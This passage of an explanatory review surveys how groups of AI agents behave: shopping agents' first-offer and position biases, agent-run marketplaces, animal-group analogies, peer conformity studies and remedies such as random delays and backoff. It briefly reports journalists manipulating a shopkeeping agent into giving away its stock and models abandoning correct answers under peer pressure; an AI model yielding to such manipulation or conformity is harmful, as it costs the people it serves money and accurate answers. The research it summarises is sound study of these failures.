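These agents did not ignore the extra names on a longer list, though a perfect shopper could have done so and lost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini sent over 100 messages per customer and still lost a fifth of its welfare. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra conversations filled the agents' context with irrelevant material and brought in more early offers from businesses that were poor matches.

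These results all reflect individual agents' behaviour rather than a group effect. As the study describes the market, no restaurant ran out of food and no customer's agent saw what the others bought, so each of the 100 customers shopped independently. The welfare loss is the combined result of the same weakness in each customer's agent.

### The first offer

Agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received. In one set of tests, GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-4b accepted it every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. Bansal and colleagues call this a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. When GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, the advantage was only 4.5-fold. It accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

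The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 purchases. With 15 purchases, the largest possible finite ratio is 14 to 1, which makes "30-fold" look like a guess. The preference for the first offer is still real, because an agent choosing at random among three offers would take the first at least 12 times out of 15 only about once in 3,500 runs.

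The claim in the study's abstract that speed beat quality is less certain. The accompanying test of list position used three identical businesses, and Bansal and colleagues mention no other set-up for the proposals. If the offers were identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. In the main market, where offers differed, GPT-4.1 and Gemini with ideal search did better than a random pick among suitable businesses. That would be unlikely if they always paid the first business to answer, unless the search had already singled out the cheapest.

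An invented example shows what the bias would cost customers if it held for unequal offers. Two restaurants meet all of Alice's requirements. Quick Taco replies in one second and charges $14, while Slow Taco replies in four seconds and charges $9. Alice would get a utility of $13 from Slow Taco, but an agent that pays the first offer buys from Quick Taco, and she gets $8. If the agents of 90 out of 100 such customers do the same, Quick Taco sells 90 plates and those customers are $450 worse off in total than if they had bought from Slow Taco. This is still an individual bias, because each agent would have made the same mistake alone.

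The market would start to change when the sellers reacted. Suppose a plate costs $7 to make. Slow Taco makes a profit of $20 on its ten sales, and cutting its price to $8 would hardly help, because most agents have paid before its offer arrives. If it buys faster software and replies in half a second, it sells 90 plates and makes $180, or $630 if it also raises its price to $14. Quick Taco then needs faster software too. Both sellers spend money on slightly faster replies that are worth nothing to Alice, and neither gains much by charging less.

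Bansal and colleagues warn of such an arms race, but their experiment could not have produced one because the sellers never adapted. The race would also need buyers' agents to keep buying quickly, which a developer could prevent by making them wait ten seconds before paying. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) nevertheless cites the 10- to 30-fold figure as a finding about AI shopping agents in general.

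### What agents pick from a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler choice with far more data. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four, and asked each model to pick one that would suit a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges across nearly 4,000 pages per model.

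They then fitted a model in which product j has a score Uⱼ and the agent chooses it with probability

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 to a product's score U. This multiplies exp(U) by 2.3 and raises a product's share of sales from 10% to about 20%. The table gives the new share of a product that starts at 10%. The bottom row is calculated from the study's estimates and leaves out the effect of another product moving down to make room.

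| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27% | 24% | 14% |

All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude the middle two columns and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. In the Microsoft study, by contrast, the stronger models showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. Those agents had only three businesses to choose from and could message all of them before choosing.

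Sales depended heavily on which AI model was shopping. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. If many shoppers' agents ran on that model, demand would shift overnight even though no product had changed.

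Some products, such as the Amazon Basics stapler, never sold. Each agent chose alone, so the concentration comes from a shared cause, and part of it comes from the prompt, which described the same typical person every time. Real customers would tell their agents different things, so these shares should not be read as a forecast of monopoly. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) finds early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but says the consequences for total demand remain underexplored.

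Sellers can also influence these choices with sales claims. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered LLMs two matched products, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the claims looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

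According to the same study, swapping the order of two products in half the trials can hide position bias. An agent that always takes the product on the left will choose each product half the time and seem to have no preference.

### When everyone wants the same supplier

In most of these tests, a seller could serve any number of buyers. The freight-market simulation *When Shippers Become Algorithms* limited how much freight each carrier could take. Fifty LLM shippers chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each carrier raised its price when it had to turn loads away and earned ratings from completed deliveries. The main runs used gpt-5.4-mini.

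On the first day, when only a shared cause was at work, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. In runs that used the same set of carriers, the same carrier was most popular with both claude-haiku-4-5 and gemini-3.5-flash.

The three most popular carriers' share of first choices then fell from 79% on the first day to about 42%, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random. In one run, the favourite's price reached its cap within 13 days and its share dropped from 74% to about 12%. Rejected loads went to other carriers, including unrated newcomers that might otherwise never have got the work they needed to earn ratings. This group effect reduced crowding at shippers' expense, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 units and their surplus halved.

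Sales spread across sellers mostly because each seller's capacity was limited. When the researchers made prices respond much more slowly, the favourite's share took longer to fall but ended up at about the same level. Sellers of software or downloads have no such limit, so buyers could crowd around one seller for longer.

### Agents that traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the belongings of the company's employees. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each volunteer's agent got $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled on the company's Slack, and closed deals without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. People then handed over the goods.

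The company ran the market four times with the same people. Only one run led to real exchanges, and in that run every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect.

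The two price advantages almost cancel, so by these estimates two Opus agents would agree on a price within 25 cents of what two Haiku agents would agree on. A better agent mostly wins money from people with worse agents, and that gain disappears once everyone has upgraded.

Anthropic also reports that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as just as fair as people with the stronger model did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. With so few people, though, the comparison could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. The volunteers were also colleagues at Anthropic, and were probably gentler with each other than strangers would be.

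In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices after a short chat about each employee's tastes. The agents' rankings matched their owners' on 61% of pairs of books, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

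Other live trials had an agent on only one side. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, journalists persuaded a shopkeeping agent to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). In a British trial of payments by AI agents, an agent bought nine small pizzas from Papa Johns. The agent belonged to the pizza chain (Neely, *The first agent payment was a pizza*, 2026), so it was more a sales channel than a shopper's assistant.

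### Repeated trade, reputation and sellers that adapt

Nobody seems to have followed a large population of buying and selling agents through months of repeated trade. The Microsoft market had 400 agents, but nothing carried over from one purchase to the next. The freight market did have a history, but its carriers set prices by a fixed formula, its reviews were always honest, and a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether loads arrived. It therefore offers little evidence of how agents would treat a seller that cheats or buys fake reviews.

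It is also unknown whether reputation would cascade among shopping agents, as popularity did in the song experiment. The sales claims that Buecheler and colleagues tested, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", were fixed text, so purchases could not change them. But estimates by Allouah and colleagues allow a rough guess. In their model, a product's sales rise with its number of reviews raised to the power γ, which is 0.42 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Gemini. Because γ is below 1, a product with twice as many reviews sells less than twice as fast. If every sale adds one review and nothing else changes, an early lead due to luck slowly fades, whereas with γ above 1, one product would eventually take nearly all the sales.

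Real differences between products would still grow. If one product is a times as attractive as another before reviews count, their sales settle at a ratio of

a^(1/(1 − γ))

For GPT-4.1, a product that is 20% more attractive would end up selling about twice as much. A shop that also moved its best-sellers to the top row would give them a further advantage, which could be enough to make an early lead gained by chance permanent. These predictions extrapolate from single choices, and nobody has tested them over repeated purchases in which earlier sales influence later ones.

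The evidence on how sellers adapt covers only a single move by one seller. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description once, which raised its market share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, though three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference. This doesn't show what would happen if all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, but their average gain would be zero because market shares always add up to 100%.

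Field data can't fill these gaps yet. According to Neely, Uber told investors that outside AI agents placed about 500 food orders and booked four rides in Halloween week 2026. That was out of roughly 320 million orders and rides, or fewer than two in a million.

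## Which models of animal groups fit AI agents

Researchers often call groups of AI agents swarms. The comparison could be useful, because biologists and physicists have spent decades working out how responses between neighbours produce flocks, shoals and ant trails. But a model of an animal group will not predict how a group of AI agents behaves if the two groups look alike for different reasons.

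A model of animal groups should meet two conditions when applied to AI agents. Individual agents must respond to others as the model assumes, and the model must correctly predict a group outcome it was not fitted to.

A model of group behaviour can match the group's outcome without describing how the agents interact. De Nobili placed agents on a grid and had each answer "yes" or "no". In the standard model of a flat magnet, where atoms align with their neighbours, fluctuations peak at the temperature where order breaks down, and the peak grows with the magnet's width L as L^1.75. De Nobili found an exponent of 1.75 ± 0.13 for agents running the small language model phi4-mini, even though their individual answers showed almost no influence from neighbours. The order came from phi4-mini's bias towards one word, which faded quickly as the sampling temperature rose.

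### Alignment in flocks

The standard model of a flock dates from 1995 and bears the name of the physicist Tamás Vicsek. As *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) sets it out, each animal takes the average direction of all those within a fixed distance and then moves forward. With some random error added, the rule is

θᵢ(t+1) = θ̄ᵢ(t) + ξᵢ(t)

where θ̄ᵢ is the average direction around animal i and ξᵢ is the error, or noise. An animal whose neighbours are heading at 0, 20 and 40 degrees turns to about 20. At high noise the animals move at random, and at low noise they all move one way, in a direction that nothing in the rule specifies, as *Equilibrium and non-equilibrium properties of active matter systems* (2026) describes. Crowding has a similar effect to lowering the noise.

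In 2006 Jerome Buhl and colleagues tested how crowding affects young locusts in a ring-shaped arena. A few locusts wandered in both directions, while a dense group marched round together. A 2008 study of starlings over Rome found that each bird responds to its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are, whereas the model assumes that each animal responds to all others within a fixed distance.

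Even animals don't reliably meet both conditions, following the model's rule and matching its group prediction. In 2025 Sercan Sayin and colleagues reported that marching locusts do not explicitly align with their neighbours, so they had matched the group prediction without following the rule. Midges don't match the group prediction. In the Vicsek model, if the distance over which the insects' movements are related doubles, a disturbance takes four times as long to die out, but the measurements that *Whodunnit?* (2026) cites for real swarms imply only about 2.6 times as long.

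### Can language models flock?

Early attempts to make AI agents flock went badly. In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT-3.5-Turbo agents to form a circle, a lattice or a V while keeping a set distance apart. The prompt mentioned the three rules of Craig Reynolds's 1987 computer flock, which are to avoid collisions, match neighbours' velocity and stay close. In nearly 60% of the circle tests, the agents all gathered at one point. But the study scored only the spacing between agents, not whether they moved in the same direction, and every agent saw all the others' positions. It therefore mainly tested geometry, and it used a model that is now very old.

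Formatting caused some of the other early failures. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025), the simulation couldn't read most of the replies to the first prompt, and no flock formed. After the researchers asked for only the heading, small clusters formed briefly.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, introduced SwarmBench, in which each agent sees only a 5 × 5 block of squares and can send only short messages to agents nearby. They tested 13 models, including o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on flocking, hunting, foraging, synchronising and pushing a heavy object. The models generally scored highest on flocking, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on pushing. Messages influenced what individual agents did next, but their content was only weakly related to the group's success, which was better predicted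 by how the agents moved.

In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to apply one local rule in every agent and tested it on three SwarmBench tasks. With 64 agents, it scored 8.23 on hunting, against 6.19 for a hand-written rule that used fading signals. Agents that exchanged ordinary messages scored 0.99, compared with 7.00 for agents that sent none. This shows that developers can build a workable local rule into LLM agents, but not that untrained agents already follow one.

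The newest models do organise themselves in some settings. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, put 12 agents on a circular track with three lanes, six travelling each way. Each agent saw only two cells ahead and behind. The agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes in all four runs with Claude Opus 5.5, but in only one of four with GPT-6.2 Astra. The lanes' directions differed between runs.

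This resembles pedestrians in a corridor more than a flock, because the prompt fixed each agent's direction and no agent had to align with others. The experiment also casts doubt on the flocking rule's noise term, which is equally strong in every situation. When a blocked agent met exactly the same situation again, Claude changed its answer about half the time and GPT about one time in twenty, but both models' answers hardly varied when one option was clearly best.

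Wang's other experiment is closer to the kind of test that flocking needs. Each of 81 agents held one of three roles, saw six neighbours and tried not to share a role with any of them. An agent can get stuck sharing a role with one neighbour when switching to either of the other roles would mean sharing with two or three. Wang offered the agents a tool that picks a role at random, with weights the agent chooses. Claude used it to get out of that position in 21 of 96 trials, while GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost never did.

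A simple simulation based on these individual rates gave Claude's groups a 94% chance of eliminating every conflict within 40 rounds, and the other models' groups at most an 8% chance. Both Claude groups succeeded, after 22 and 34 rounds. The other models' groups started from the same state as the first Claude group and still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds. Two successes are few, but Wang used the right method by measuring the individual response first and then checking the group. However, the model these results support comes from the physics of slowly cooled materials, not from animals.

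None of these flocking tests measured alignment itself, meaning how far an agent turns in response to its neighbours. Most of them told the agents to flock, so a good score mainly shows that a model can follow that instruction. The circle experiment by Ezaki and colleagues did measure a response of this kind, and the format of the description determined whether the agents came to match one another.

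There is also evidence against the averaging that the flocking rule assumes. An animal that averages never turns further than its most extreme neighbour, but *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that LLM agents' opinions move outside the range of their starting opinions. Its results also contradict a well-known prediction of flocking models, that a few informed animals can steer a group. Making 10% of the agents stubborn barely moved the average opinion, but it cut the rate of consensus from 100% to zero in groups made up of one Llama model. These results concern opinions rather than directions of travel, so they don't rule out flocking, but they are a reason not to assume averaging.

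### Quorums

In a quorum response, an animal largely ignores a few others and follows readily once enough of them have acted. A common form of the curve is

P = xᵏ / (xᵏ + Tᵏ)

where x is the number of others that have acted, T is the number at which the animal follows half the time, and k sets how abrupt the change is. With T = 3 and k = 4, one leader attracts a follower about 1% of the time, two leaders 16% and six leaders 94%.

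Ashley Ward and colleagues tested this on sticklebacks in 2008 by pulling model fish through a tank. A single replica strongly influenced a fish on its own. When there was a risk from a predator, groups of four or eight largely ignored one replica, but two could sway them. This protects a shoal from copying one fish's mistake.

The majority rule that De Marzo and colleagues measured in LLM agents has a similar S shape. It also meets the second condition, because curves measured on single agents predicted which groups would stay on the side they disfavoured. The fish model is a better match for these agents than models of flocking, ant trails or primate group sizes. However, the prediction follows from the measured curve alone and does not depend on the fish model.

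The curve also has to be measured again for each use, because its position depends on the topic and the wording of the prompt. The number of contacts matters too, since neither a fixed number nor a fixed share of contacts worked as the quorum in Baumann and Starnini's measurements. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* (2026) adds that the format of a meeting changes how LLM agents influence each other, even when each pair meets equally often. Stickleback behaviour also varies with conditions, as the effect of the predator shows, but the wording of the prompt is an additional source of variation for LLM agents.

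The benefit of a quorum may not carry over to AI agents at all. Ward's simulations predicted faster and more accurate decisions because each fish had some information of its own, but the agents in the majority experiments had none to pool.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares quorum sensing in bacteria with a program that samples several answers from LLMs and acts once enough of them agree. A developer sets that threshold in the software, so the program is not evidence of how agents respond to one another.

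### Ant trails

Ants lay a chemical, pheromone, as they walk, and later ants prefer the stronger trail. In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge with two equal branches. Traffic was even at first, but most of it ended up on one branch. If A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, the next ant takes the first with probability

P(A) = (K + A)ⁿ / [(K + A)ⁿ + (K + B)ⁿ]

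The team's data fitted K ≈ 20, which mutes the effect of the first few ants, and n ≈ 2.

The exponent n determines whether a lead grows. Suppose 600 ants have taken one branch and 400 the other. With n = 2, the next ant joins the majority 69% of the time, which is more than the majority's 60% share, so the lead widens. With n = 1 and no K, the chance is exactly 60% and the lead tends to persist, while with n below 1 the lead shrinks.

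Visible counts of downloads or recommendations resemble pheromone trails, and agents do respond to them, as the song experiment showed. But where the exponent can be estimated, it is lower than the ants'. For shopping agents choosing by number of reviews, Allouah and colleagues' highest estimate was 0.74. At that value, an agent choosing between two otherwise equal products with 600 and 400 reviews would pick the one with more reviews only 57% of the time. On the wiki where OpenAI's test agents left notes, a page with ten recent edits had an eightfold advantage over a page with one, which implies an exponent of about 0.9. The wiki's list of recent edits is the closest thing to a real trail, because old edits drop off it much as pheromone evaporates, whereas a download counter never goes down.

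Here too, a researcher can't identify the mechanism from a similar curve alone. Near an even split, the ants' rule with n = 2 is almost the same as the majority rule with β = 2, and both give an option with a 60% majority a 69% chance of being chosen next. To tell the rules apart, the researcher would have to know whether the agents were responding to others' current choices or to traces that had built up over time.

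Agents can also read a trace, which ants cannot. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes, which each agent took to be its own. Two of the agents each had half of the same calculation, and neither could finish without a number that the other had worked out. No prompt mentioned other agents. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. When the agents had private stores instead, they never both got the right answer.

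The strength of a trace did not affect this behaviour. Each number appeared once, under a name such as "C_A", and the agents used it because they recognised what it was. In one run, an agent found a wrong answer to its own problem in the store, judged it incorrect and submitted the right one. The effect also depended on the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, agents read one another's notes in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50.

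Some ant simulations provide even less evidence about the language models behind them. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) prompts each "ant" to explore early on and later to favour the path with the better ratio of pheromone to distance, so any trail that forms mostly reflects the prompt.

### Primate group sizes

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo and colleagues compared LLMs with primates. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had reported in 1992 that primate species with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, live in larger groups. De Marzo's team found that the largest group in which an LLM could agree on a meaningless label grew exponentially with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They also plotted humans at a group size of about 200, based on Dunbar's work, and the point lay close to the trend line for LLMs. The review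 by Starnini and colleagues repeats the analogy.

Both relationships slope upward but otherwise have little in common. Dunbar's data relate brain anatomy to how many animals live together, while the LLM figures relate a test score to how many agents can reach unanimity before chance makes it impractically slow. The curves also differ in shape, since the primate relationship is a power law. The LLM curve is based on at most eight models and leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the team found no limit on group size.

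The proposed causes differ even more. Dunbar argues that keeping track of relationships takes brainpower. The LLM agents had no relationships to track, because they had no memory and saw the others only as random names in a list. Their limit apparently came from how they used that list. When Itkin gave GPT-4o a tally of the opinions, its limit disappeared.

The sizes also depend heavily on the definition. De Marzo and colleagues required the majority force to be strong enough for complete agreement, and got about 80 agents for GPT-4o. Itkin required it to be strong enough only for a lasting majority, and got about 900. DeepSeek's chat model has no limit under Itkin's definition, but its limit would be about 45 agents under De Marzo and colleagues' definition. Of the six models Itkin tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 show no limit under either definition.

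### How the models compare

| Mechanism | Evidence required | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment in flocks | Agents turn towards their neighbours' average direction, and the measured response predicts when a flock forms | Some models flock when asked, but the tests did not measure the turning response; opinions break the averaging rule | Not established |
| Quorum response | A steep response to how many others have acted, which predicts when groups tip | Both, in agents without memory that see everyone's choice; the curve shifts with topic, wording and number of contacts | Fits, if measured for each use |
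| Ant trails | Choices rise with accumulated traces, with an exponent above 1, and groups lock in as predicted | Choices rise with counts, but the two available exponents are below 1; agents also judge what a trace means | Fits only loosely |
| Primate group size | A limit on how many relationships an agent can track, which rises with ability | A limit in some older models that a simple tally removed in GPT-4o | Does not fit |

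## Ways to predict and dampen group effects

The quorum curve fits AI agents only after someone has measured it for the specific task, so biology offers no general formula for preventing harmful group behaviour. Designers can still control what agents see, how they respond to it, when they act, and what stops a runaway process. They can also test a population of agents before releasing it.

| Point in the loop | Remedy | Evidence |
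|---|---|---|
| What agents see | Hide counts until enough agents have chosen | Proposed |
| | Show fewer peers, or spread attention more evenly | Tested in experiments |
| | Remove names and group labels | Tested in experiments |
| How they respond | Instructions to resist the majority | Tested in experiments, with a serious cost |
| | Reasoning before answering | Tested in experiments, with mixed results |
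| | Checking answers against an outside source | Proposed |
| When they act | Random delay and backoff | Used in deployed systems |
| What stops them | Rate limits, caps and shutdown | Used in deployed systems |
| Before release | A test of the whole population | Proposed |

The use of a remedy in deployed systems shows that it is practical but doesn't show that it works. For example, English Wikipedia limits how fast bots may edit, but Mathbot and FrescoBot still undid each other's work for more than two years.

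### What agents see

Hiding the early counts keeps the first few choices from deciding all the others. In the gadget example, about one cascade in four ends on the wrong option. Suppose the shop hides the count until 25 people have chosen. Those 25 follow their private hints, and their majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. If everyone else in a crowd of 1,000 then follows that majority, an average of about 25 people choose wrongly, instead of about 250.

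Hiding the counts prevents the first 25 agents from learning from each other. It also prevents agents from avoiding a crowd, so it is a poor idea for restaurants with limited seating.

The calculation assumes independent hints, which copies of one model don't have. At the correlation found in the prediction-market study, 25 copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, so revealing their count would greatly overstate the number of independent opinions. In the song experiment, agents saw counts either from the start or not at all, so the results don't show whether a delay would help LLM agents.

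Showing each agent fewer peers has a clearer effect. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open-weight models questions, first without and then with scripted answers from supposed peers. On MMLU, one wrong peer made the average model abandon 11.2% of its correct answers for the peer's, and four peers giving the same wrong answer raised this to 22.8%. For short factual questions, which are harder to check by reasoning, the figures were 42.5% and 71.0%.

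However, an agent that sees only one peer may miss the one that is right. A single correct peer in an otherwise wrong group lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and 16 on the factual questions. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) similarly found that models gave up correct answers about 2.2 times as often when a wrong panel was unanimous as when it was divided. A system that shows agents a sample of their peers should therefore avoid showing a unanimous sample when the whole group is divided.

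Liu and colleagues propose spreading attention more evenly instead of cutting it. Their scheme gives every source a divisor that starts at 1. After each round, the software multiplies the divisor by the attention the source received, measured as a multiple of the average. It then divides the source's weight for every reader by the new divisor. If a source receives 12 times the average, its weight falls to a twelfth in the next round. Liu and colleagues prove that herding disappears in their model once every source receives equal attention, and report that the scheme also removed it in tests with LLM agents.

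Giving every agent equal attention wastes expertise, though. Suppose 23 agents typically miss the true value by 10 units and one agent misses it by 1. If their errors are independent, a plain average of all 24 estimates is typically off by about 2, so the group would do better to use the expert's estimate alone.

Names and labels affect conformity too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models conformed more when ballots carried names. The exceptions were GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 16.7% when they were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. Adding a correct peer from the other group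 to a wrong majority from the model's own group raised the adoption rate to 21.4%.

Labelling all peers as outsiders might make agents less likely to follow a correct majority as well as a wrong one. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so their models may have discounted outsiders whether or not the outsiders were right.

### How agents respond

Hussain and Nielbo measured resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when all its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers are right. They tested five prompting methods that ask for an immediate answer. Every method that clearly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, including one they had designed to avoid this trade-off by telling the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name.

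The strongest earlier method, Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. On questions where either the model or its unanimous peers are right, but not both, Reflection improves the total score only if the model is right on more than about 66% of them. Four independent peers of equal skill who all agree will usually be right, so Reflection would do more harm than good with such peers. It makes more sense when the peers are likely to share a mistake.

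Reasoning before answering was a partial exception. On mathematics and physical science questions in MMLU, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It had no clear effect on subjects that depend on recall, and on a set of very hard science questions it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. Hussain and Nielbo propose that reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer without its peers. They divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the general pattern, which is a weakness, but a rater unfamiliar with the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

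*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for four smaller models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When all six simulated peers were wrong, step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of correct answers the models abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them accept fewer corrections from peers who were right. One likely reason is that the models wrote out their reasoning before seeing the peers' answers, then stuck to it even when it was wrong. Smaller models also get fewer derivations right. When asked to reflect afterwards, the models mostly returned to their first answers, which undid good changes as well as bad ones.

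That study's numbers don't fully support its title. Compared with a mixed group of peers, six wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 points, while six correct peers raised beneficial changes by only 19. But the correct answer already led in the mixed group, where three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. Six correct peers therefore only extended that lead, while six wrong peers reversed it. On MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite imbalance, with unanimous correct peers correcting about 60% of wrong answers and unanimous wrong peers overturning about 25% of correct ones.

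Hu shows why it is difficult for software to let agents change their answers freely and then block the harmful changes. A change is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct, so a filter that recognises harmful changes must also recognise correct first answers. If the filter relies on the model's own signals, such as stated confidence or internal activity, its accuracy is limited by how well those signals identify correct first answers.

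Hu scored the signals by how often they would rank a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signal for each combination of model and test scored between 0.64 and 0.89. In Hu's simple model of a group, a filter would need to score about 0.96 to prevent wrong consensus on hard questions. Hu also altered the models' internal activity directly. This changed how often they revised their answers but didn't separate good revisions from bad ones.

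This limit doesn't apply to information from outside the model. An agent that runs the code, looks up the source or measures the queue gets evidence beyond its own first answer and what its peers told it. Hussain and Nielbo expect such checks to improve both resistance and receptivity, but have not tested this.

### When agents act

Random delays can keep agents from all acting at once. Under the UK's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It draws a new delay, to the nearest second, each time. Manufacturers must make it possible to extend the maximum remotely to 1,800 seconds.

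Suppose cheap electricity begins at midnight and 10,000 owners have set their chargers to start then. Without a delay, all 10,000 start at almost the same second. With it, the average rate is

10,000 / 600 ≈ 17 starts per second

Some seconds will be busier by chance, but even the busiest will typically have only about 30 starts, so the peak rate falls by a factor of more than 300.

The delay doesn't change the final load. At 7 kW each, a common rating for home chargers, 10,000 cars draw 70 MW, and since charging takes hours, nearly all of them will be charging by ten past midnight. The delay turns a sudden jump of 70 MW into a rise of 7 MW a minute. That gives the grid time to adjust, but it won't prevent an overload on a local line that can supply only 550 of the 1,000 chargers connected to it.

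More generally, suppose N agents each use a resource for a time D and start at random within a period W. If D is shorter than W, the number using it at once is about

N × D / W

Adding a random delay before each agent starts its task works much better when tasks are short. If each task lasts longer than the window over which the starts are spread, all the agents end up using the shared resource at the same time. But if 10,000 web requests that take two seconds each are spread over ten minutes, only about 33 run at a time.

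The government calls the danger "herding" in *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation on new rules, although the chargers respond to a common price, not to each other. The 2021 regulations let users override the delay, which some companies took to mean that users could switch it off permanently. The government proposed limiting each override to a single charging session and extending the delay to heat pumps and home batteries. It expected the new charger rules to take effect in late 2026. The trade body BEAMA, in its *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering Letter*, reported strong support among heating manufacturers for an exemption, because their appliances run most of the time and frequent delays could make homes less comfortable.

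Backoff applies the same idea to failed requests. After each failure, an agent picks a random moment within a waiting period, and the period doubles every time. Suppose 1,000 agents call a service that can answer 100 requests a second:

| Attempt | Agents still trying | Spread over | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | one moment | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 1 second | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 2 seconds | 200 |
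| 4 | 600 | 4 seconds | 400 |
| 5 | 200 | 8 seconds | 200 |

This simplified version takes about 15 seconds and 3,500 requests. If every agent instead retried every second, the service would clear the queue in about 10 seconds but receive 5,500 requests. A service that slows down under overload might never recover from that. Doubling the wait without randomising it would be worse, because all 900 agents would retry at the same time. Ethernet networks have used randomised backoff since the 1970s. It suits agents that can wait without causing harm, unlike a robotaxi at a dark junction.

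Spreading decisions over time can also create a group effect. Agents that choose at the same moment can't see each other's choices. If they choose over ten minutes while a counter shows the choices made so far, later agents can follow earlier ones, which makes a cascade possible.

### What stops a runaway process

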